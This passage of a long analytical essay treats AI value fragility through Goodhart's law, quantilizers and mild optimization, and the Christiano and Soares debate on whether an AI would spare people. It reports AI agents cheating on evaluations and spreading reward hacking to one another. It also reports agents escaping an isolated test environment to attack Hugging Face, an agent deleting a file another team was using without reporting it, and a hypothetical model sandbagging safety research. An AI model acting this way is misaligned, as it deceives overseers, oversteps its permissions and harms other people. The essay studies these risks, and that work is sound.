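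Pursuing the proxy without restraint was worse than ordinary behaviour in all five tests, and in traffic the true score became about 25 times as bad. An AI's goal can therefore fit its developers' wishes well in everyday conditions and still lead it to do much worse than if nobody had trained it. However, these tests aren't a random sample, since several come from earlier research on how proxies fail.

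When restrained, AIs pursuing the same imperfect proxies avoided the worst results, but how much good they did varied greatly by task. In traffic, the restrained AI achieved 84 per cent of the improvement that training on the true goal produced. It achieved 86 per cent for insulin but only 21 per cent for the pandemic.

### Agents that cheat

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once an AI could deliberately manipulate its proxy, which their models were too weak to do. By 2026, AI agents working on long tasks with real software were regularly manipulating their proxies. Researchers therefore now also count how often an agent cheats by passing a task's checks in a way that breaks the rules or defeats the task's purpose.

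In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in cybersecurity tests where a model has to find a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and some probed the testing software for leaked answers. All five models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 per cent), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 per cent, according to a Chinese press report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI used another AI model to detect cheating and warned that this model may have missed some.

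Such rates depend heavily on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The strictest warning reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but it led four of the models to cheat more.

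More recent models do better on at least one test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, and it shows that making agents more capable does not inevitably make them cheat often.

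Rare cheating can cause a disproportionate loss, because some acts do more damage than others. If each act spoiled only one task, an agent that cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs would lose at most 0.8 per cent of the value of its work, which would be graceful degradation. But in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. An agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs, independently each time, has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that even a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable.

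Agents also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate cheat successfully. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to fool a test's scoring system. Agents from the same test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A low average rate of cheating therefore does not rule out a sudden failure, because one agent's cheating makes others more likely to cheat.

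### Does good conduct most of the time show mostly good values?

A low rate of cheating is some evidence of good values, especially if the agent could have gained by cheating and had no reason to expect anyone to notice. Faisal mentions research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If cheating tends to go with other faults, an agent that doesn't cheat is less likely to have them.

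But a cheating rate describes how an agent behaves in a particular situation. Dreadnode's warnings cut cheating by about three-quarters without changing the models, and Vaid's agents went from rarely cheating to nearly always cheating because of what they had just read. It would be strange to say that their values had gone from mostly good to mostly bad. An agent's average conduct in a test may reflect the conditions of the test more than the agent's values.

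Poor conduct can also look like a lack of ability. Suppose a model deliberately does worse on coding tasks when researchers present them as safety research, and doesn't say so. Anyone who saw only its results on those tasks would probably conclude that the tasks were hard. The poor work wouldn't necessarily be a sign of bad values, since the model might have ethical doubts about the research. An AI that shares some human values might act on them in ways its developers neither want nor notice.

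An average can also hide which situations an agent handles badly. An average cheating rate of 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios could mean that an agent slips occasionally in all of them, or that it cheats 20 per cent of the time in one and never in the others. Random slips might stay rare however much power the agent had. But an agent whose goal is wrong in one kind of situation does well only until that situation arises. A more powerful version could bring about that situation far more often, so its test record would be a poor guide to the future it would create.

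## Does the danger come from imperfect goals or from maximizing them?

If a flaw in an AI's goal does little harm until a more powerful version searches for the one situation where it matters, the danger may come from the search. People also have imperfect goals, but pursuing them with ordinary, divided attention seldom causes disasters. On this view, value fragility results from extreme optimization, so an AI that shared most human values would be safe enough as long as it used mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for its most extreme fulfilment.

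This can't be true of every goal. An AI that pursues paperclips mildly makes fewer than one that pursues them hard, but it doesn't put the effort it saves into music or medicine. It may leave people room to produce those things themselves, which is worth a lot, but its own work produces nothing good.

The view is more plausible when the goals are close. Suppose an AI tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but counts an answer as honest if every sentence is true, even if the whole is misleading. It could help people with tax forms and recipes for years without anyone noticing a problem. But if it searches a million possible answers for the one most likely to persuade someone, it may choose one that leaves the reader with a false belief even though every sentence is true. Nobody has worked out in general how hard an AI must optimize before a given difference in values matters.

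### Why similar goals separate at the extremes

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral views to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, moral views that agree about giving to charity and not robbing the poor can lead to very different conclusions when taken to extremes.

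Even when two measures stay correlated throughout their range, the top scorer on one may not be the top scorer on the other. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, notes that the tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. He explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every ten people at least four standard deviations above average in intelligence, more than 400 are at least three above. About ten of those 400 will also be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but probably none of the top ten will be, so the richest person usually comes from the larger group.

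If we know only how intelligent people are, the most intelligent are still the most likely to be rich. Lewis notes that when two traits have a correlation of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above average on one will typically be two above average on the other. If an AI's values were correlated with ours in this way, it would produce better futures the harder it optimized, though it would miss the best one.

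*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this effect, regressional Goodhart, from extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches states so unlike the familiar ones that the measure no longer tracks the goal. Extremal Goodhart tends to appear at higher levels of optimization. Adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent deliberately games the measure, tends to appear at higher levels still, and that agent has a reason to behave well until the tests are over. An AI's good record at low power is therefore weak evidence about how it would act at high power.

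*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective an optimizer can safely be when its measure is the sum of true value and an independent error. If the measure has a very high correlation with true value, 0.99, and value and error both follow bell curves, higher scores remain a useful guide until the optimizer is choosing from roughly the top one in 50 billion options. If very large errors are much more common, the paper's rule of thumb for the same correlation is to select no more narrowly than the top 14 per cent. Under that rule, a correlation of 0.9 puts the limit at about the top half, and choosing safely from the top 1 per cent takes a correlation of 0.99995.

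Going past the limit can also be useless instead of harmful. Suppose an AI scores each option by its true value plus an error. The true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are always positive, average 0.1 and become steadily rarer as they get larger (an exponential distribution). As the AI requires a higher score, the average true value of its choice rises to 0.9, which most people would consider an excellent future, and stays there however high the required score gets.

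All these results assume that the errors have nothing to do with true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If value and error follow bell curves centred on zero, the average true value of options that score above a high threshold *m* is about:

*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of true value, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance, which is negative if the AI tends to overrate bad options. When *a* is larger than *b*, the result is always positive, so raising the threshold keeps increasing true value. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.3, the AI gets 0.78 units of true value for each unit of score.

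But the errors might be larger than the differences in true value and tend to be highest where true value is lowest. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the same formula gives −0.25 units of true value for each unit of score, so the AI does more harm the further it raises the score. This could happen to a website that ranks stories by clicks if the most clickable stories were mostly false. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with very large errors in which true value falls to its minimum as the score rises. Whether hard optimization ruins an imperfect goal therefore depends on the kind of errors in the goal.

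### One wrong rating at the railway junction

Cross and colleagues use a railway junction to show how optimizing power and error interact. People rate both trains going straight on at 0.9, the two slower routes at 0.7 and 0.4, and a crash at 0. A Boltzmann optimizer, an agent that follows the formula for optimizing power given earlier, weights each outcome by *e*^(*k* × the agent's own rating of that outcome).

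Take the agent that rates the crash at 1.0 and everything else correctly. At *k* = 1 its weights are 2.46, 2.01, 1.49 and 2.72, which add up to 8.68. The expected human value is:

(0.9 × 2.46 + 0.7 × 2.01 + 0.4 × 1.49 + 0 × 2.72)/8.68 = 0.49

The table compares this agent with one that has no false ratings and another whose only mistake is rating the 0.7 outcome at 1.0. All four outcomes start out equally likely.

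| Agent's mistake | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | Unlimited power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| **Overrates a slow route** | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| **Overrates the crash** | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0 |

Ruin requires both a powerful agent and a goal that misjudges something terrible. At low power, the agent that overrates the crash is barely worse than no agent, and nearly all the damage comes as its power increases. That supports the view that extreme optimization causes the fragility. But the agent that overrates a slow route also has an imperfect goal, and its results with unlimited power are still much better than where they started. They peak and then decline slightly as its power grows, so a somewhat weaker version would have done better.

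The starting odds matter as well. Left to chance, the trains crash a quarter of the time, far more often than a real railway would accept. Suppose the agent instead starts from the habits of experienced signallers, who send both trains straight on 70 per cent of the time, turn one train 20 per cent of the time and the other 9.9 per cent, and cause a crash 0.1 per cent of the time. Their average result is worth 0.81. The agent that overrates the crash now raises this to 0.89 at *k* = 10, because it sends both trains straight on more often and crashes are still rare. It does serious damage only at much higher power, with average results worth 0.74 at *k* = 50 and 0.03 at *k* = 100.

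### Picking at random from the best tenth

At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, researcher Jessica Taylor turned the idea of staying near trusted behaviour into an AI design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. A quantilizer starts with a range of actions, weighted perhaps by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of those at random, according to their original weights.

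With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer discards nine-tenths of the range and makes the remaining actions ten times as likely, so the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the AI chose from the whole range with the original probabilities. In general the limit is 1/*q* times, so with *q* = 0.01 it is a hundred times. This holds however badly the AI's goal misjudges an action, provided that harm can't be negative.

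Applied to the four railway outcomes with equal odds, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that overrates the crash chooses evenly between crashing the trains and sending both straight on. The result is worth 0.45. That is far better than the 0 a maximizer would get, but worse than the 0.50 that pure chance would give, because a range in which a quarter of the actions cause a crash never deserved anyone's trust. The signallers' habits are a much better range:

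| Fraction *q* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| **1** (copies the signallers) | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| **0.5** | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| **0.1** | 1% | 0.89 |
| **0.01** | 10% | 0.81 |
| **0.001** | 100% | 0 |

A moderate quantilizer does better than the signallers, but a very selective one crashes the trains every time. The best *q* depends on how common the hidden disasters are among the high-scoring actions, which the designers don't know.

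The random choice is essential because an AI that instead maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual behaviour usually settles on one particular action, which could be the disastrous one. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to choosing from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. A random apple is very likely fine, but a search for the most extreme apple may turn up only bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies this to a robot whose reward reading is wrong in some places. The robot finds many ways to get a high reading and picks one at random, which works if the true high rewards far outnumber the false ones.

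*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. The people whose actions make up the range must usually avoid the harms that the AI's goal leaves out, and the amount by which the goal can underrate an action must be limited. If actions can be far better than the goal suggests but only somewhat worse, either maximizing or plain imitation offers a better guarantee than quantilization. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation offers any guarantee. *when to use quantilization* argues that this last case would apply to an AI with a fully general task, because its actions could have enormous good or bad effects far into the future.

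Carey also compared quantilizers with maximizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play as the trusted range. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but was scored on how far right it was, so the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a robot had to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, so the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three.

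Quantilizers compared less well with imitators. In the hopping task, the most selective quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) did much better than an AI that copied everyone. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three where the theory gave them a guarantee. That guarantee covers the worst case, and evidently we can't infer much from it about ordinary performance.

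Other problems appear when the AI acts many times. An AI that picks from the top half of actions makes any single action at most twice as likely as it was among people, but over 20 steps it can make a particular sequence 2^20 (about a million) times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Treating the whole sequence as one choice restores the limit, but then the trusted range has to consist of complete plans.

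People have decades of railway records from which to build a trusted range, but no records of arranging a galaxy. Quantilizers therefore offer the most protection in familiar work, where mistakes tend to be smaller and easier to correct, and the least in the distant future that worries Yudkowsky.

### Good enough, or stopping in time

Satisficing, a simpler kind of mild optimization, means accepting any option that is good enough. An AI at the railway junction that accepted anything it rated at 0.8 or more would accept either two trains going straight on or a crash, and would choose whichever it happened to consider first. Lowering the standard to 0.7 would add the better of the slow routes but wouldn't rule out the crash.

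Satisficing works better if the AI cares about other things too. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* considers teachers who get a bonus when their pupils' test scores pass a fixed mark. Good teachers who care about real learning are confident their pupils will pass, so they can ignore the test and teach well, while weak teachers drill their pupils for the exam. If the bonus rose with every extra point, the good teachers would have a reason to drill too. Similarly, an AI with many human values might pursue the others if one goal was easy to satisfy, but an AI with no other values would have nothing good to pursue.

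Neth describes a policy of "chill optimization", in which people restrain the AI from outside. They give it the best proxy they can think of for what they value, let it work, switch it off if things start to get worse, and try again with a better proxy. They only need to be able to tell whether things are improving, which doesn't require measuring what they value.

People who stop the AI slightly late can still keep most of the improvement. On the curve that fitted one kind of over-optimization experiment, with the numbers used earlier, the improvement peaks at 1.25 when the AI has moved a distance of 2.5 from its original behaviour. Stopping at 3.5 keeps an improvement of 1.05, and stopping at 4.5 keeps 0.45. At 5.5, the result is 0.55 worse than at the start.

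Some losses come suddenly, though, and a fall in value can have causes other than the AI. If a country's health worsens after an AI takes over its hospitals, the cause might be the AI or it might be an epidemic, and the AI might even be reducing deaths. Neth adds that people may have legal or institutional reasons to keep using a proxy even when it is clearly failing.

### The process between values and outcomes

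Some alignment researchers treat value fragility as a measure of how much worse the outcome gets when an AI's values change slightly. This depends on the process that turns those values into outcomes, which people who argue about fragility often leave unstated. One person may picture a maximizer that no one can change once it is switched on, while another pictures many AI systems that people keep adjusting. They could agree exactly on how far the AI's values are from ours and still disagree about whether the future will be any good.

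For example, a flawed system that recommends videos does less damage, even with the same goal, if people watch for ten minutes a day and switch to something else when they get annoyed. If people keep the ability to correct AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they can correct mistakes faster than the systems gain influence. Yudkowsky originally claimed that the future needs a goal system with human values to shape it, and people who can still direct the future are such a system.

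The last two paragraphs make the argument for fragility more precise but don't refute it. Someone who expects a single maximizer to take control can accept everything in them and remain just as pessimistic. The dispute is then about what kinds of AI people will build.

### Will AI systems maximize anything?

Some critics doubt that an AI would pursue one fixed goal for long enough to ruin the future. They think an AI agent's values depend on its situation, so it may want one thing while writing code and another while comforting a grieving customer. Formally, its values are a function of both the state of the world and the context in which the AI considers it. Such an agent might start gathering computers for a large plan, then lose interest a day later when its context changes.

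One argument for this picture is based on counting possible rankings. There are six ways to rank three outcomes. An agent that can rank them differently in each of three contexts has 6³ = 216 possible sets of rankings, and only six of these have the same ranking in all three contexts. An agent chosen at random would therefore have a 1 in 36 chance of having a fixed ranking, and that chance falls very quickly as the number of outcomes and contexts grows.

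However, training doesn't choose agents at random, so this is weak evidence about real ones. The maze agents described at the start had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in their training required it. But in the experiments on cheating, a stricter warning or seeing a teammate succeed could greatly change how an agent behaved. Today's agents seem to have some stable preferences and others that shift with what they have just read.

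Changeable goals would make an AI less likely to take over the world, since that requires sustained effort. They would help less against harm that can be done in a few hours. An AI that wanted something terrible in one context out of a thousand, and met a thousand contexts a day, might do lasting damage in its first week that its better values in other contexts couldn't undo.

An AI that starts without a single clear goal may also develop one. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares, who expects the first minds that humanity makes to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. This doesn't reassure Soares, because he thinks such a mind's eventual behaviour will depend on the details of how it reflects on its conflicting impulses and resolves them. If it resolved them into one consistent goal, it could become a maximizer that nobody had designed. Whether capable minds tend to do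 this is an open question. Humans have been reflecting for thousands of years, and most haven't become maximizers.

### Would a mild AI stay mild?

A satisficing AI could undo its own restraint by building a maximizer, because a maximizer would be an effective way to meet the satisficer's modest standard. A quantilizer is less likely to do this. MIRI points out that if building a maximizer is very unusual within the trusted range of actions, the quantilizer will rarely choose it, even if a maximizer would serve its goal very well.

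That defence is weaker now than it was in 2015, because people now routinely write and launch AI agents, and a range of actions based on what people do will include this. If one engineer in a thousand would use an unrestrained optimizer on a hard problem, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might do the same up to 10 per cent of the time. Designers could remove such actions from the range if they could recognize them all.

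Mild agents may also seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis, which are agents that pick at random from the highest-scoring plans. If 90 of the 100 highest-scoring plans begin by acquiring money and computers, an AI that picks one of them at random will usually begin that way. But the paper's analysis gives every option equal weight at the start. Starting weights based on human behaviour would give little weight to plans for seizing control, since people rarely carry them out.

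Competition could erode restraint even if every individual AI stayed mild. Suppose a company with a cautious AI grows by 2 per cent a year, while an equally wealthy rival with a ruthless one grows by 3 per cent because of that difference. After a century the rival has about 73 per cent of their combined wealth, and after five centuries more than 99 per cent. Neth notes that developers already train AI systems under heavy optimization pressure, which will probably increase if they keep adding computing power.

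The ruthless company would not always win, and it may shrink if its AI pursues a proxy so hard that the power grid fails or its customers leave. Buyers want agents that do the job they asked for, and some of the most capable agents in the recent tests of cheating cheated least. Competition therefore discourages over-optimization that customers notice in time, but not harms that fall on other people or appear decades later. A developer that held back to prevent those harms would need its rivals to do the same.

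Cross and colleagues see quantilizers as one possible way forward, partly because people might find them easier to redirect after finding a mistake, whereas a maximizer might try to get around the correction. This suggests that people could keep an AI's optimization weak only while they were unsure of its values, and let it optimize harder in areas where they had checked them.

### What restraint gives up

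An AI that never looks for the best option will rarely find it. The 1/*q* limit applies to good actions as well as harmful ones. If people would find a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will find it at most once in a hundred million. Holding back an AI with the right goal only makes the future worse. At the railway junction, the agent with entirely correct values achieves 0.61 at a power of 1, when it could have achieved 0.90.

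How much value an AI loses by not maximizing depends on how much better the best options are than the merely good ones. Suppose an AI with perfect values can use a galaxy in a million different ways and picks at random from the top tenth. If the chance that a use is worth more than *x* is *e*^(−*x*), the AI's median choice is worth about 3.0 and the best use about 13.8, so it typically gets around 22 per cent of the best feasible value. If the chance is 1/*x*, a few uses are enormously better than the rest. The median choice is then worth 20 and the best use around a million, so the AI typically gets about one part in 50,000.

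On a linear view with a fat tail, mild optimization therefore loses nearly all the possible value even when the AI's goal is flawless. People who hold such a view have to choose between an AI that optimizes hard, and so needs almost perfect values, and a safe one that achieves almost nothing by their standards. On a bounded view, there would be little reason to risk optimizing harder, because a use of resources ten times as good as the typical one, repeated over billions of galaxies, would be more than enough to come close to the ceiling.

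The table sets how far an AI's goals overlap with human values against how intensely it pursues them:

| | Mild optimization | Extreme optimization |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearly all human values** | Good in familiar surroundings; close to the best on easygoing views but far below it on fussy ones | Close to the best if every error is small; worthless if the AI gives its top rating to something terrible that it can bring about |
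| **Hardly any human values** | Little of value from the AI itself, though people may survive and go on creating it | Almost nothing of value, unless the AI leaves people some resources of their own |

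## Would a small amount of care for people secure a small good future?

An AI with mostly alien goals might leave people some resources if it also cared about them a little. People sometimes do this for weaker creatures, as when a government building a motorway pays for a tunnel so that toads can cross underneath, because a planner cares about them. If an AI could reach billions of galaxies, even a tiny share of its resources might be enough to give people a very good place to live.

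### Christiano's argument for a little kindness

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for this possibility in a long exchange of comments with Soares. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it killed nobody. He objected only to the claim that an AI would be so indifferent to people that it would use them for their atoms.

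Christiano used "kindness" to mean concern for what existing weak creatures want for themselves. He measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping them get it. He thought humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth, but he understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. Humans are the only minds of this sort anyone has seen, so he found it strange to be confident that the next ones would be a million times less kind.

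Human kindness is only one example, so it is weak evidence, and even weaker if people chose to ask about kindness because they have it. Humans like ice cream, but that is no reason to expect an AI to like it. Christiano replies that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species were not kind itself.

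He also sees reasons to expect some kindness from AI systems. Developers train them to imitate people and reward them for being kind, or at least appearing so. A mind with many loosely related preferences is also more likely to have a kind one among them. And a little kindness would cost an AI so little that a rival without it would gain almost nothing. If an AI spent a millionth of its income on people, and its wealth otherwise grew by 3 per cent a year, a completely selfish rival that started with the same wealth would need more than 20 million years to become twice as rich as it.

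Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining their feelings. Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes it more likely that other minds would be kind too. People might be a rare exception if a single accident had made them kind, but if ten accidents each added a little kindness, another sort of mind probably has a few such accidents in its own history.

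One counterargument that Christiano found compelling is that evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He accepts that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it, but he doubts that ordinary training tasks are like that.

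### A little sunlight

An AI won't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources, as Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so the AI would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for our daylight. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

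People probably couldn't buy the sunlight either. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the stronger country may still gain more by taking the weaker one's land. After cars arrived, horses could still do useful work, but that work was often worth less than the cost of their hay.

Yudkowsky says he meant his comparison only as an answer to people who think the solar system is so large that an AI would leave Earth alone even if it didn't care about us. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare the resources. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

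Readers pointed out that Arnault has given large sums to charity, perhaps $100 million in total, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. However, he chose the causes himself, and they include the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. Another reader thought that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. That is true if the AI has some respect for what belongs to others, but an AI that wanted only energy would have no reason to treat the two requests differently.

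An AI that cared about people might still not care enough to keep them alive. One commenter imagines an AI willing to spend a dollar on each person's survival, but a place with air and food would cost far more than that while machines were taking the planet apart. Sparing people might also require the greatest sacrifice at the beginning, when Earth was most of what the AI had. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could burn the living things on Earth for a quick supply of energy. A faster start might let it reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

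### Helping people the way they want

Soares agrees that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would also want to teach it about friendship, rather than just give it what it wanted.

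This could prevent even a very cheap act of kindness. An agent may be willing to spend a millionth of its wealth on helping fish, but instead spend the money on something it likes slightly better. Another participant in the exchange thought an AI with some fondness for humanlike minds might prefer to create new ones closer to its ideal, leaving the people who already existed with nothing.

Christiano replied that most people who want to help someone will stop and try something else if that person hates the help. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, likewise treats niceness towards those with different values as part of human ethical traditions. People do override the wishes of creatures they care for, as when they neuter a cat, but few would call it kind to kill the cat and replace it with a more affectionate one.

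*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* takes up the same dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI has a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go badly. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. In most of them the AI misinterprets the phrase, and in others its remaining goals interfere. The last column of the table considers what would happen if it also cared what people thought of the result:

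| What the AI does | Source of the problem | If it cared what people thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Grants any wish that uses little energy,** until someone wishes for humanity's destruction | Interpretation | Avoidable only if it asks everyone first |
| **Keeps people apart and grants their wishes,** so that most ruin their minds or lives | Interpretation | Partly remains, since a person with a ruined mind may approve |
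| **Satisfies every desire,** including spite and revenge | Interpretation | Mostly avoidable, since the victims would object |
| **Enforces the values of the 2020s** for tens of thousands of years | Interpretation | Avoidable, since people would object as they outgrew them |
| **Counts nearly all living things as people** and builds a paradise for nematode worms | Interpretation | Remains if people's opinions count for no more than the worms' interests |
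| **Steers people's development** to suit its own strange tastes | Other goals | Remains, since people may like what they have become |
| **Copies everyone's brain into a small simulation and leaves them alone,** so that the first to master it rules forever | Both: it is stingy with matter and misunderstands freedom | Avoidable if it keeps listening to everyone, including those the ruler silences |

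Caring about people's opinions would therefore prevent many of the misinterpretations, if the AI asked the right people before it acted. It would do much less to prevent interference. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans who love nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that loved humanity might similarly want to edit us, and it could also change how we feel about being edited.

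Soares was less worried about help people would hate than about a series of changes they would accept one at a time. Suppose a woman lets an AI make her slightly harder to upset each year. She approves of every change, and after 50 years she doesn't mind that her children have stopped calling. She would have refused the first change if she had known this would happen. An AI could avoid this by warning her at the start, but it would have to care about her earlier judgement as well as her present contentment.

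Another participant thought an AI that was unsure how to help could leave people alone. This would avoid most of the cases in the table, and it would be easier for the AI than working out what people would want if they were wiser. But the AI would still have to leave them sunlight and a habitable planet.

A related argument is that respect for people's objections might not have to be perfect. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that a slightly odd idea of a cat matters much less for recognizing cats in photographs than for producing the most catlike image possible. He suggests that honest people rule out lies and then choose between the remaining options on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing they could do.

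If an AI treated a refusal as a reason to rule out a plan, a slightly odd idea of what counts as refusal might do little harm. If it tried to maximize human approval, the result could be grotesque. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with other strong goals may look for a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid, such as changing people's minds so that they no longer refuse.

### When a little concern is enough

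Carlsmith describes an exception to value fragility in which an AI intrinsically cares how things go according to other people's values. This concern could make up for many values the AI lacks. For example, the AI could provide novelty to someone who loves it without sharing that love, because it would want that person to have whatever they valued.

A small amount of care for people works best if their values don't need many resources. A family that wants a long life in a pleasant valley can have nearly everything it hopes for from a tiny part of the universe. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources used would still lose almost everything they hoped for.

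It also matters whether the AI's own goals need many resources. Suppose it scores each future by adding a score for its own goals to a millionth of a score for how things go for people. It has 20 billion galaxies to divide. Each score can be linear, reaching 1 only with all the galaxies, or bounded, following the earlier formula with *K* at one galaxy. The AI then divides the galaxies as follows:

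| AI's own goals | Its concern for people | Galaxies it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Linear | None |
| **Linear** | Bounded | About 140 |
| **Bounded** | Bounded | About 20 million |
| **Bounded** | Linear | About 19.9 billion |

In the top row, every galaxy is worth a million times as much to the AI when it serves the AI's own goals as when it serves people's, so people get nothing. In the second row, the first galaxies do people so much good that the AI gives them some. Once people have *n* galaxies, one more adds about 1/(*n* + 1)² to their score. The AI stops giving when a millionth of that equals the 1/20,000,000,000 it would gain by keeping the galaxy. This happens when (*n* + 1)² is 20,000, so people get about 140 galaxies.

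A slight concern for people can therefore get them nothing, a small share or nearly everything. If the concern in the second row had a weight of a trillionth, the AI wouldn't give up even one galaxy. But if a single star were enough to get people halfway to the ceiling, an AI with the same weight would give them about 100,000 of the 10^22 stars within reach. Christiano avoids this complication by defining kindness as the share of its resources an AI spends on people. His argument then needs an AI that spends something on them, and evidence of a slight preference for their welfare doesn't establish that.

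Some human wants, such as the desire for food, are easy to satisfy fully, and Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI goals like that. Such an AI might have little use for most of the universe. But if even one of an AI's many goals always benefits from more resources, the AI would compete with people for every spare galaxy.

Carlsmith also has some sympathy for the worry that niceness is a narrow target. If an AI optimized hard for a slightly wrong version of it, the result might be as bad as with any other value. He thinks it is an open question whether human niceness arose through processes so peculiar that AI systems are unlikely to share it.

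### Where the disagreement remains

Soares changed his mind a little during the exchange. At first he guessed that people would die, though he wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90 per cent. He later came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with unintended goals would keep people alive and reshape them to its taste, but said he didn't know what he would finally conclude. Christiano thought that if an AI spent even a billionth of its resources on kindness, nobody would have to die.

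Much of the remaining dispute is about how natural it is for a mind to treat others well. Soares could believe that many kinds of mind would grant weaker creatures' wishes within some budget, but he doubts that many would treat those creatures in a way the creatures would still endorse on reflection. Christiano thinks ordinary respect for autonomy, without an exact copy of human ethics, is enough to avoid outcomes as bad as death.

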